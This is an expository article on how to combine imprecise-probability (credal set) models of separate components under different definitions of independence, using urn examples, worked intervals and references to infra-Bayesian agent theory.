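# Independence for imprecise probabilities, and building an agent's world model from separate parts

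## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, and what a modular world model requires

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief as a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. It has a long history in statistics, economics and engineering. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, also list recent uses in machine learning, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with such beliefs. Sets let a modeller record how much is unknown as well as how likely things are, but they make models harder to combine. A modeller who has a single distribution for each of two independent things can multiply them to get a model of both. For sets, there are several definitions of "independent", and each gives a different combined model from the same parts.

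### An urn with three unknown balls

Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, start from an urn of ten balls. Five are red, two are white, and the other three are red or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball at random is therefore from 0.5 to 0.8, and the description gives no reason to favour any number in that range. It supports a belief made up of every distribution with P(red) from 0.5 to 0.8. This is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Most authors require it to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). An ordinary probabilistic belief is a credal set with one member, and complete ignorance is the set of all distributions.

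Given the contents of the urn, the draw is a matter of ordinary chance, but the agent assigns no single probability to what those contents are. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.

Expected values are now ranges. A ticket that pays 3 if the ball is red and costs 2 if it is white has expected value 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 under a distribution with P(red) = p. This runs from 0.5 to 2 as p runs from 0.5 to 0.8. The smallest value over the credal set is the *lower expectation* and the largest is the *upper expectation*, though many authors call them the lower and upper prevision. For a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, these values are the event's lower and upper probability.

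Strictly, the urn can hold only five, six, seven or eight red balls, so there are four possible distributions. Their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains them, includes every probability of red from 0.5 to 0.8. Its *extreme points*, the members that are not mixtures of other members, are the two ends of that range. Since an expected value is linear in the distribution, its minimum and maximum always occur at extreme points, so it is enough to calculate it at the two ends. Replacing the four distributions with their hull therefore changes no lower or upper expectation. Couso and colleagues conclude that convexity has no significance for behaviour, with one exception that appears only when two draws share the same unknown composition.

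With more than two outcomes, a credal set contains more information than a list of intervals. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) gives an example with eight patients and a blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. Five results read "A or B", one reads AB and two read O. Judged by these frequencies, the share of group A lies anywhere between 0 and 5/8, and group B makes up the rest of the 5/8. One treatment has effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O, and a rival has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Both have an expected effectiveness between 0.425 and 0.4875, but they are not interchangeable. The rival does best if all five uncertain patients are in group A, which is where the first treatment does worst. The two expected values add up to 0.9125 under every distribution in the set. The two intervals alone do not record this link, which is the kind of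 information a joint model is meant to keep.

### Beliefs as bets

A *gamble* is a function that assigns a gain or loss to each outcome. One can ask an agent which gambles it would accept instead of asking for its probabilities, and Couso and colleagues give three rules for extending its answer to other gambles. Any gamble that cannot lose is acceptable, as are any non-negative multiple of an acceptable gamble and the sum of any two acceptable gambles. Collections of gambles closed under these rules correspond to credal sets. The credal set for a collection contains every distribution under which all the accepted gambles have an expected value of zero or more. Conversely, the collection for a credal set contains every gamble whose expected value is zero or more under all the distributions in the set.

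On this reading, the lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price the agent would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. For a ticket that pays 1 on red, the agent with the urn buys at 0.5 or less and sells at 0.8 or more. At 0.6 it does neither, because buying would lose money on average if the urn holds five red balls, and selling would if it holds eight. An agent with a single distribution has one fair price, and it buys below that price and sells above it.

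People do seem to bet this way. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn as its opening example. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion, so P(red) is 1/3, while P(green) and P(blue) each range from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on green. Quaeghebeur, using a smaller urn of the same kind, adds that people would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No single distribution fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the reverse. Lower probabilities fit both, because red has a lower probability of 1/3 and green 0, while "green or blue" has 2/3 and "red or blue" 1/3.

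### Two variables at once

A joint credal set is a set of joint distributions over several variables. The *marginal credal set* for X contains the X-marginal of every member. The *conditional credal set* for X given an observation contains the distributions for X obtained by conditioning each member that gives the observation a positive probability. One of Quaeghebeur's exercises uses the joint distributions below, where γ can be any number from −3/9 to 3/9.

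| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = − | 3/9 − γ | 1/9 |
| Y = + | 2/9 | 3/9 + γ |

The marginal probability of X = 0 is 5/9 − γ, so it lies between 2/9 and 8/9. The conditional probability of X = 0 lies between 1/4 and 1 given Y = +, and between 0 and 6/7 given Y = −. Both conditional intervals are longer than the marginal one (3/4 and 6/7 against 2/3), so observing either value of Y makes the agent's beliefs about X less precise.

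### Why ordinary probability is modular

For a single distribution, independence of X and Y has two common definitions. One is that the joint distribution factorises: p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for all values. The other is that X is irrelevant to Y, meaning that learning X does not change the agent's probabilities for Y: p(y | x) = p(y). Apart from values with probability zero, which need separate care, the two definitions are equivalent because any joint distribution satisfies p(x, y) = p(x)p(y | x). The product is symmetric in X and Y, so if X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X.

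The equivalence makes modelling modular. A modeller usually judges, from evidence or causes, that two things have no bearing on each other. The product formula then determines the joint model from the marginals. Quaeghebeur notes that one can learn marginal and conditional probabilities directly and use them together to define the joint distribution. Specifying a general distribution over twenty on-off switches takes 1,048,575 numbers, but if the switches are independent it takes only twenty.

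In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, Kosoy (2023) points out that when an agent treats its environment as an unstructured list of states, the computing time needed to plan and the data needed to learn both grow with the length of the list. A world of many objects has far too many states for that, so a realistic agent has to exploit structure, such as parts of the world that lie far apart in space, and needs what Kosoy calls a compositional language to describe it. One candidate language has an operation for uniting parts that do not interact, and the best policy for any environment it describes can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy listed a version for imprecise beliefs as further work.

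### Why an agent might hold sets

The usual reason to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one is scarce data. Quaeghebeur predicts the next ball from an urn of unknown composition by adding a small number s of imaginary observations, whose colour is unknown, to the n real ones. If an event occurred k times, its lower probability is k/(n + s) and its upper probability is (k + s)/(n + s). After the draws red, green, red, white, white, with s = 2, the probability that the next ball is black or white lies between 2/7 and 4/7. With no draws, the interval is 0 to 1. With 200 white balls in 500 draws, the observed frequency is still two fifths, but the interval narrows to roughly 0.398 to 0.402.

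A Bayesian prior over the urn's composition also accounts for sample size, but it fixes a price for every bet before the first draw, on no evidence. The rule with imaginary observations also involves an arbitrary choice, the value of s. Some gaps do not close with more data of the same kind. For example, data from ten thousand more patients would leave the cheap blood test just as unable to separate A from B. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) addresses a related problem in machine learning, where the data distribution often shifts between training and use. It proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets and derives bounds on the learned model's risk.

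The deeper reason is *nonrealizability*. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over a class of hypotheses, and the standard guarantees assume that the class contains the true environment. When it does not, the learner still has a posterior, but that posterior may never predict well. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows this with a learner who assumes that a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin of fixed unknown bias. Suppose the flips come in blocks of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and gives the next flip a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, of landing heads. The next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every later block the learner again favours the outcome that is about to stop, and each time the error lasts longer.

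Kosoy argues that a realistic agent cannot avoid this position. To compute a nearly optimal policy, the agent needs hypotheses for which it can feasibly find one, and those are usually hypotheses it can feasibly simulate. It cannot feasibly simulate the real world, and other agents add to the difficulty, because if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about open-ended deployment, where the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

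A set of distributions helps because it only has to include the true one. An agent can hold a hypothesis that specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open, and such a hypothesis can be correct even when every fully specified hypothesis available to the agent is wrong. Sets are one response to nonrealizability. Kosoy also lists attempts to derive better guarantees from priors that favour simple hypotheses, and to prove that a learner does nearly as well as the closest hypothesis in its class allows.

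Gelb also has a betting example that bears directly on independence. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each has a 1/2 probability of the answer being yes. A powerful predictor, Omega, picks which one to ask Bob, who may bet yes, bet no, or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob has a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's pick. Under any such distribution, the winning probabilities of "always yes" and "always no" add up to one, so at least one of them wins half the time or more, and Bob expects to gain at least five cents. But if the answers are independent, any betting plan Bob adopts is right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of rounds, Omega, who can foresee the answers and the plan, asks a question Bob gets wrong, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

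Ingrid's credal set contains every way in which Omega's pick might depend on the answers. For each betting plan, some member of the set gives the same loss of 47.5 cents, while refusing gives zero under every member, so Ingrid refuses if she goes by lower expectations. Bob could also avoid the loss by supposing that his bet influences the answer, which Gelb regards as an odd belief about causes. Bob's mistake came from having to settle on one account of how two parts of the world, the answers and the pick, were connected, rather than from his beliefs about either question.

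### Six tests for a way of joining parts

For credal sets, factorising and mutual irrelevance are no longer equivalent. Lynch (2024), in a short essay also called *Compositional imprecise probability*, notes that two sets of distributions have no canonical joint and that several of the candidates are useful. Couso and colleagues pair their urn with one where the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and ask how likely it is that two balls, one from each urn, have the same colour. The probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1 under the loosest notion of independence they consider, and from 0.38 to 0.62 under one of the strictest.

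Multiplication no longer settles how to combine independent components, so it helps to list what it guaranteed for precise probabilities. Let K and L be credal sets for two components, and let K ⊗ L be the joint model that a given construction builds from them.

1. *Recovery.* Each part's beliefs come back out of the joint: the marginal credal sets of K ⊗ L are K and L. If a marginal comes out smaller, the act of joining has invented information; if larger, it has thrown some away.

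2. *Order.* Starting with K and adding L gives the same joint as starting with L and adding K. Liell-Cock and Staton make this a requirement on any language for imprecise probability and observe that the standard treatment, based on convex sets, fails it. The treatment allows the resolution of one Knightian uncertainty to depend on the outcome of another, so it matters which comes earlier.

3. *Grouping.* With a further component M, joining K to L and then adding M gives the same result as joining K to the combination of L and M. Without this, two teams that assemble the same parts in different sub-assemblies end up with different world models.

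4. *Unused part.* Adding a component that no question refers to changes no answer. For a plain product this is recovery again, applied to everything except the added component. It becomes a separate demand when a model is a procedure whose steps consult the results of earlier steps.

5. *Sharpening.* If K shrinks to a subset of itself, K ⊗ L shrinks or stays the same. Smaller credal sets have narrower or equal intervals for every quantity, so more knowledge about a part should never make the agent vaguer about the whole. Ordinary probability has no counterpart to this test, because a single distribution has nothing to shrink to.

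6. *Separate evidence.* If the agent judges two parts independent, then learning the value of one leaves the credal set for the other as it was. Suppose an agent knows the contents of the two urns and keeps every joint distribution compatible with them. Before any draw its probability of red from the added urn is 0.3 to 0.7. After it sees the ball from the original urn, whichever colour that is, the interval is 0 to 1. The name for this widening is *dilation*, and an agent subject to it cannot look at one part of its world without losing its grip on another.

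## Deciding which kind of independence the evidence supports

Whether an agent has to accept dilation between the two urns depends on what it knows about how the balls are drawn. Couso and colleagues keep the contents of the urns fixed and vary the way the balls are drawn. Urn 1 is the original urn, with a chance of red from 0.5 to 0.8. Urn 2 also holds ten balls, three red, three white and four of unknown colour, so its chance of red is from 0.3 to 0.7. Let X and Y be the colours of the balls drawn from urns 1 and 2, with credal sets K₁ and K₂. Each way of drawing the balls justifies a different definition of independence, which gives a different joint model from K₁ and K₂.

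In *Concept splintering in Imprecise Probability*, Gietelink Oldenziel says a concept "splinters" when definitions that are equivalent in one theory stop being equivalent in a more general one. For credal sets, independence splinters into three conditions: the joint distribution factorises, X is irrelevant to Y, and Y is irrelevant to X. Gietelink Oldenziel calls the first condition aleatoric, meaning that it concerns chance in the world. The other two are about what the agent would learn.

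A definition of independence can be used to test an existing joint set or to build one. A modeller usually has only K₁ and K₂, and many joint sets with those marginals satisfy the same definition. Couso and colleagues then take the largest, which adds the least information beyond the judgement of independence. They also assume that every pair of colours is possible and that no colour has probability zero, because conditioning on events of probability zero raises separate difficulties.

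### Knowing the parts and nothing else

Suppose the balls in each urn are numbered 1 to 10, and someone picks one random number and takes the ball with that number from both urns. The colours of the two balls may then depend on each other in any way. The red balls in urn 1 may have the same numbers as the red balls in urn 2, or the same numbers as the white balls there. An agent that cannot rule out such a procedure has to keep every joint distribution whose marginals lie in K₁ and K₂. This model is called *unknown interaction*. In betting terms, the agent directly accepts only gambles on the colour of a single ball, and these determine its attitude to any gamble on both colours.

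The agent's information about the two urns is still independent. For any P₁ in K₁ and P₂ in K₂, some member of the joint set has both as its marginals, so learning the exact contents of urn 1 would tell the agent nothing about the contents of urn 2. Couso and colleagues call this independence of the marginal sets. It concerns the contents of the urns and doesn't restrict the draw.

In another version, the balls of unknown colour start out unpainted. Someone draws one ball from each urn, independently, and only then paints any bare ball red or white, by a procedure the agent knows nothing about. Both balls are already red with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Both are bare with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the painter may then make them match, make them differ, or toss a coin. This version illustrates *random set independence*. A mass function m assigns probability to sets of colours instead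 of single colours. For urn 1, it gives 0.5 to {red}, 0.2 to {white} and 0.3 to {red, white}. The joint mass function is the product m(A × B) = m₁(A)m₂(B), and the joint credal set contains every distribution that divides each of these masses among the pairs in A × B.

The definition applies only to credal sets that come from a mass function, and it suits coarse instruments, such as a blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. Two patients may arrive independently, yet nobody knows how their true groups relate when both results read "A or B". Learning about one variable still changes the agent's beliefs about the other. After the agent sees a red ball from urn 1, the probability of red from urn 2 ranges from 15/71 to 56/71 (about 0.21 to 0.79), because the painter may look at one ball before painting the other.

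### Judgements about learning

X is *epistemically irrelevant* to Y when learning X makes no difference to Y, meaning that the conditional credal set for Y, given any value of X, is K₂. The conditional sets have to be compared with K₂ because they can equal each other and still differ from it. Under unknown interaction, for example, either colour from urn 1 leads to the same interval for urn 2, but that interval is wider than the one the agent started with. In *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, a review of the field, Cozman considers a looser definition that compares the conditional sets only with each other, and finds it bizarre. Under that definition, an agent could have an exact probability for Y, lose it completely whatever X turned out to be, and still count X as irrelevant.

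The largest joint set that satisfies the proper definition is the *irrelevant natural extension*. It contains every distribution of the form P₁(x)P₂(y | x), where P₁ lies in K₁ and each P₂(· | x) lies in K₂. The conditional distribution P₂(· | x) may vary with x.

The matching story has a third urn. The agent knows the same about it as about urn 2, but the unknown balls in the two urns may differ in colour. The next ball comes from urn 2 if the ball from urn 1 is red, and from urn 3 if it is white. The agent's interval for red on the next draw is 0.3 to 0.7 either way, so X is irrelevant to Y. The physical chance of red may still depend on X, since urn 2 might have seven red balls and urn 3 only three.

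Irrelevance fails in the other direction. Suppose urn 1 has eight red balls, urn 2 seven and urn 3 three. Two reds have probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and white followed by red has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Given a red second ball, the probability that the first was red is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.903. If the urns instead have five, three and seven red balls, that probability is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3. So a red second ball widens the agent's interval for a red first ball from 0.5–0.8 to 0.3–0.903. The second ball's colour is evidence about which urn it came from, but the agent does not know which urn that evidence favours.

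Because of this asymmetry, learning one variable can even turn the agent's exact probability for the other into an interval. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (De Campos and Moral, 2013; first appeared in 1995) gives a joint set in which one variable has an interval of 0.5 to 0.8 and the other has a probability of exactly 0.3. Learning the second variable doesn't change the first one's interval, but learning the first replaces the 0.3 with an interval, which is about 0.21 to 0.3 for one value and 0.3 to 0.52 for the other.

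*Epistemic independence* is irrelevance in both directions. The largest joint set that satisfies it, the *independent natural extension*, contains every distribution whose conditionals for Y given each x lie in K₂ and whose conditionals for X given each y lie in K₁. This set excludes the three-urn story but still allows some physical dependence. For example, one member gives two reds a probability of 28/59, red then white 12/59, white then red 7/59 and two whites 12/59. The second ball is then red with probability 0.7 if the first is red and about 0.37 if it is white, both inside the range for urn 2. The first ball is red with probability 0.8 if the second is red and 0.5 if it is white, both inside the range for urn 1.

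With finitely many outcomes, the independent natural extension always exists. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) recounts that Miranda and Zaffalon found cases on infinite spaces where it does not exist, when they conditioned on single values and used Walley's standard of consistency. Vicig had already proved that it exists for lower probabilities by conditioning on events and using Williams's standard instead.

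### Separate random mechanisms

Now let two people who have never met draw the balls, each from one urn, each at random. Couso and colleagues list four conditions that this story meets:

- (a) each outcome comes from a random experiment with a single, though unknown, probability distribution;
- (b) the two distributions lie in K₁ and K₂;
- (c) the experiments are stochastically independent, so the true joint distribution is the product of the two;
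- (d) the agent knows of no relationship between the two distributions that would rule out some of the pairs.

Under these conditions the joint model is the convex hull of all products P₁ × P₂, and the parts are *strongly independent*. For the urns, this set has four extreme points, one for each pairing of eight or five red balls in urn 1 with seven or three in urn 2. Learning the colour of one draw does not change the credal set for the other. The evidence for (c) is usually causal, namely that nothing about one draw could have affected the other.

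The convex hull matters because mixing product distributions can produce one that does not factorise. Cozman's review shows this with an example of Richard Jeffrey's. Take two yes-or-no variables, and two distributions under which they are independent. One gives each variable a probability of 1/3 of being 0, and the other gives each 2/3. In an equal mixture of the two, each variable is 0 with probability 1/2, so independence would require both to be 0 with probability 1/4. The actual probability is (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, so the mixture does not factorise. De Campos and Moral prove more generally that if every member of a convex set factorises, at least one of the two marginal sets must contain only a single distribution.

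A modeller who wants every member to factorise therefore has to give up convexity. *Complete independence* means keeping the set of products without taking its convex hull. The set and its hull have the same lower and upper expectations, and the two models give different results only in some choices among three or more options. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, prefers the unconvexified set and says he does not understand why most authors do not. The reasoning is that someone may believe that one ordinary probability model is correct but not know some of its numbers. That person should keep all the models that fit, and has no reason to add mixtures that are not among them.

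The Russian mathematician V. P. Kuznetsov proposed another definition. X and Y are *Kuznetsov independent* if, for all functions f and g, the interval of expected values for f(X)g(Y) is the product of the intervals for f(X) and g(Y). Cozman and de Campos (2014), in *Kuznetsov independence for interval-valued expectations and sets of probability distributions*, prove that the largest joint set satisfying this condition always contains the strongly independent one. If all lower probabilities are positive, it also lies within the independent natural extension. For two binary variables, it equals the strongly independent set. For a pair of three-valued variables, they found a function with a lower expectation of zero under strong independence and −14.5 under Kuznetsov's definition. The condition is natural for anyone who multiplies intervals, but it has no urn example to motivate it, and Cozman,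 in his review, finds it hard to imagine a behavioural justification. It is unclear what a modeller could know that would support Kuznetsov independence and nothing stronger.

### Known links between the unknowns

Condition (d) fails if the agent learns that the seven unknown balls in the two urns are all the same colour. The draws are still independent, but only two products remain possible, one with eight red balls in urn 1 and seven in urn 2, and the other with five and three. Couso and colleagues call the general case *independence in the selection*, where every extreme point of the joint set factorises but the set need not contain every product. The extra knowledge can narrow the bounds a great deal. The probability of drawing a white ball from urn 1 and a red one from urn 2 now lies between 0.14 and 0.15, while under strong independence it could be from 0.06 to 0.35.

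This is still a weak kind of independence. If the twenty balls are all red or all white, both possible distributions factorise, but seeing one ball is enough to know the colour of the other. De Campos and Moral use the same example to argue that factorising should be a property of the whole set, which leads them to the hull of all products.

A milder version is more worrying, because no test of irrelevance detects it. Suppose both urns have nine red balls and one white, or both have one red and nine white. The interval for red from urn 2 is 0.1 to 0.9. It stays the same after a red ball is drawn from urn 1, because conditioning acts on each distribution separately and removes only those that gave the observation probability zero. The urns therefore meet the definition of epistemic independence, even though most people would now bet on red from urn 2.

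*Repetition independence* is the case where the agent knows that both outcomes follow the same unknown distribution, as with repeated flips of one coin. The joint set is the convex hull of the products P × P. This is the usual assumption in statistics, where the data are independent repetitions of one experiment. It is also the only case where replacing a set with its convex hull too early changes an answer. For example, suppose two urns have the contents of urn 1, with the same number of red balls in each, and a ticket pays 3 for red then white and 1 for two reds. If the chance of red is p, the ticket is worth 3p(1 − p) + p² = 3p − 2p², which has a maximum of 1.125 at p = 0.75. An urn of ten balls can't have p = 0.75, and the nearest possible values, 0.7 and 0.8, both give 1.12. An agent that takes the convex hull of the four possible compositions before it forms the products therefore gets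 an upper expectation of 1.125, which is too high.

### From what one knows to what one may assume

For given marginals, the set of joint distributions shrinks as the assumption strengthens from unknown interaction to strong independence, and a known link shrinks it further. An agent that assumes less than its evidence supports ends up vaguer than necessary, but its set still contains the true distribution. If it assumes more, its set may exclude the true distribution.

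| What you know | What you may assume |
|---|---|
| Each part by itself, and nothing about how they are connected | Unknown interaction |
| Each part gives a coarse reading, the readings are independent, and nothing is known about the detail behind them | Random set independence |
| Learning X would not change your beliefs about Y; you have no view on the reverse | Epistemic irrelevance of X to Y |
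| Learning either would not change your beliefs about the other; you know nothing of the mechanisms | Epistemic independence |
| Each outcome has a fixed, unknown chance, the random mechanisms are separate, and you know no link between the chances | Strong independence, or complete independence if the set need not be convex |
| The same, but a known link rules out some pairs of chances | Independence in the selection, with only the remaining pairs |
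| The same, and the two chances are equal | Repetition independence |

The names vary between authors. Cozman's review uses "strict" for complete independence, "strong" for what Couso and colleagues call independence in the selection, and "strong extension" for the hull of all products. In an earlier book, Walley called that hull a type-1 product and repetition independence a type-2 product.

### Walley against Couso and Moral

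Couso, Moral and Walley agree that strong independence is usually right for outcomes of separate random experiments, but at the end of their 1999 paper they disagree about all other cases. Many uncertain matters involve no random mechanism. For example, whether an old manuscript is genuine and whether a distant star has planets are already fixed, and an agent may have informative but imprecise beliefs about each.

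For such cases Walley prefers the epistemic definitions because they have a simple behavioural meaning: learning about one matter doesn't change which gambles the agent accepts on the other. Couso and Moral think strong independence still applies, provided that causally unrelated procedures produce the two values. Couso, Moral and Walley concede that, without an assumption of stochastic independence, strong independence had no behavioural justification at the time. Their paper *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000) names strong and epistemic independence as the kinds that apply most often.

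The two definitions agree if the agent knows nothing about either matter, when both yield the set of all joint distributions, and if it has exact probabilities for both, when both yield the ordinary product. Between these extremes, Walley's choice is awkward because the independent natural extension for the manuscript and the star contains distributions under which planets are more likely if the manuscript is genuine, which nobody believes. A defender can answer that a credal set only summarises which bets the agent accepts, and that its members are not hypotheses about the world. On that view, the set contains these distributions because the agent has not accepted any bet that would exclude them, and the question is whether it should.

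The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has proposed a principle that implies it should: nobody should pay for irrelevant information before making a choice. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, illustrate the principle with a patient in Brussels who can have one of two treatments. If the weather at the South Pole has no bearing on the patient's condition, it is unreasonable to pay to learn the weather and choose the treatment based on it.

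Jeffrey's mixture breaks this rule. Suppose one bet wins 1 if Y is 0 and loses 1 otherwise, and a second bet does the opposite. Under the mixture each bet is worth nothing, but X and Y agree with probability 5/9, so using X to choose between the bets is worth 1/9. An agent that may choose any option that is best under some member of its set could pay to use X this way. De Bock and de Cooman prove that such an agent obeys Seidenfeld's rule exactly when every member of its set factorises. This gives behavioural support to complete independence, though not to the convex hull. At least one of the two authors has doubts about the rule. If the agent cannot rank the two treatments, it is not obvious why it must rank one of them above choosing between them by the weather.

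Moral and Cano found a justification for strong independence itself, which Cozman's review generalises. Roughly, two variables are strongly independent if they are epistemically independent and remain so after the agent adds any new information about either one alone. Some epistemically independent variables do not remain so. Suppose X and Y each have a probability of being 0 between 2/5 and 1/2, and the agent then learns that the probability of Y being 0 is exactly 4/9. If it removes from the independent natural extension every distribution that gives a different probability, one of those left assigns 2/9 to each of the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1/3 to (1, 1). Under this distribution, the probability that Y is 0 given that X is 1 is 2/5 instead of 4/9. Learning X can therefore change the agent's probabilities for Y, although the agent had learned nothing about a connection between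 them.

Cozman raises the objection that the agent could go back to the marginals, add the new information there, and build the independent natural extension again. This works if the agent has kept the marginals and its judgement of independence. An agent that stores only the joint model cannot do it, so Moral and Cano's argument still applies to that agent.

Cozman offers another argument for strong independence, based on *exchangeability*, the judgement that the order of repeated observations makes no difference. Suppose an agent considers long series of observations of X and of Y, and judges that reordering either series makes no difference. A version of de Finetti's theorem then implies that every distribution in the agent's set is a mixture of products. If each extreme point of the set also puts all its weight on one pair of chances, strong independence follows. The argument needs repeatable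 observations, so it is little help with the manuscript and the star.

De Cooman and Miranda (2012) continue Walley's approach in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, where they use epistemic irrelevance and independence to combine separate sets of acceptable gambles. But the approach has problems with more variables. Cozman (2000) shows in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* that epistemic independence violates properties one would want when reading independence off a graph.

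### Independence as a statement about sets

De Bock defends irrelevance on different grounds. If a set of distributions represents the agent's beliefs, then "independence should be a statement about such sets", and not about their individual elements. X is irrelevant to Y if the same constraints apply to Y whatever X is. De Bock sees no reason why Y should then be irrelevant to X, and quotes the statistician Philip Dawid asking why it must be. Direction also matters to people who build models. Most would object to reversing the arrows in a chain from smoking to lung cancer to a test result, although for ordinary probabilities the reversed chain implies the same independences.

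This is persuasive when the evidence has a direction, as when a modeller knows how a test responds to a disease. Two components learned side by side have no arrow between them, and in that case De Bock's own definition requires each to be irrelevant to the other.

De Bock also argues that irrelevance is more realistic where exact independence is only a convenient approximation, since it permits mild correlation. The amount of correlation it permits depends on the marginals. In De Bock's example, two coins each have a chance of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, and the joint set includes a distribution in which they match only a quarter of the time, which is a correlation of −0.5. If the agent learns that both coins are exactly fair, the permitted correlation drops to zero, even though the agent has learned nothing about how the coins are connected. The amount of dependence a model allows should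 reflect evidence about dependence, but here it results from ignorance about each coin's bias. The point about sets seems right as an account of what irrelevance means, but it is a poor reason to use irrelevance as a model of approximate independence.

### Separate training data

Most modellers choose strong independence, often without much argument. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) acknowledges that there is no single way to combine local credal sets and adopts the strong version as "a practical choice". The usual mistake is to think this choice is safe because the components came from separate data. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) observes that independence assumptions are common in applied risk models because people often estimate the parameters separately or take them from different sources. But how the modeller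 learned about the parts has no bearing on condition (c), which concerns how the world produces the outcomes.

Suppose one night in five is freezing. On freezing nights, ice forms with probability one half and ambulances run late with probability one half, independently of each other. On mild nights neither happens. Each event then happens on 10 percent of nights, and the probability of both on the same night is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. One component learns the rate of ice from road sensors, and another learns the rate of late ambulances from dispatch records. Both have plenty of data, and each has a credal set from 0.08 to 0.12. Strong independence puts the probability of both events between 0.0064 and 0.0144, so the true value is more than three times the upper limit. More data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 0.01. Unknown interaction gives 0 to 0.12, which is vague but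 includes the true value.

The convex hull can still contain the true distribution when the components share a hidden common cause. Here the true distribution is a mixture of two products, one for freezing nights and one for mild nights. The convex hull contains such a mixture as long as the chances in each state lie in the components' credal sets. Sets that ran from 0 to 0.5 would have covered both states. Sets learned from data pooled over all nights narrow around the average chances as the data grows, so they become less likely to include the chances in either state.

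Knowledge of the mechanisms, or records of both events on the same nights, would support strong independence. Where neither is available, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* recommends using bounds that hold under any dependence, and checking dependence wherever it could change the conclusion. A planner who would send the same number of ambulances at every probability from 0 to 12 percent does not need to resolve the question of dependence.

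## Calculating the joint model of two components

Each kind of independence has its own method for combining K₁ and K₂ into a joint model, and the urn example is small enough to work through every method by hand. Let p be the chance of red from urn 1, between 0.5 and 0.8, and q the chance of red from urn 2, between 0.3 and 0.7. We want the probability that the two balls match in colour. Couso and colleagues give all the intervals below except the one for urn 2 irrelevant to urn 1, which follows from the method for urn 1 irrelevant to urn 2 with the urns swapped.

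| Model | Recipe | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Linked unknown balls | Multiply only the pairs of extreme points that the link allows | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Strong independence | Multiply every pair of extreme points | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Epistemic independence | Solve a linear programme | 19/59 to 40/59 (about 0.32 to 0.68) |
| Urn 1 irrelevant to urn 2 | Nest the expectations, urn 2 inside | 0.30 to 0.70 |
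| Urn 2 irrelevant to urn 1 | Nest the expectations, urn 1 inside | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Random set independence | Multiply masses, then take the worst case within each | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Unknown interaction | Constrain the marginals only | 0 to 1 |

### Multiplying extreme points

If the draws are independent, the balls match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For a fixed q this is linear in p, and for a fixed p it is linear in q, so its largest and smallest values occur where both chances are at an end of their range. That leaves four cases:

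| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Strong independence therefore gives 0.38 to 0.62. The same method works for any quantity that depends on both balls. The bounds on its expected value are the smallest and largest results from calculating it under each product of an extreme point of K₁ and an extreme point of K₂. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon prove in *Independent Natural Extension* that these products are exactly the extreme points of the joint set, so the list of products is complete and has no redundant entries.

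A known link between the urns removes entries from the list. If the seven unknown balls are all the same colour, p = 0.8 goes with q = 0.7 and p = 0.5 with q = 0.3, so the interval is 0.50 to 0.62. If the unknown balls in urn 1 are the opposite colour to those in urn 2, the other two cases remain, and the interval is 0.38 to 0.50.

### Nesting lower expectations

If the agent judges only that urn 1 is irrelevant to urn 2, it can calculate the lower probability of a match in two steps. It first finds the lower probability of a match given each possible ball from urn 1. If that ball is red, a match requires a red ball from urn 2, which has lower probability 0.3. If it is white, a match requires a white ball from urn 2, which also has lower probability 0.3. The agent then takes the lower expectation of these two values over urn 1, which is 0.3 because both values are 0.3. The same steps with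 upper probabilities and expectations give an upper probability of 0.7.

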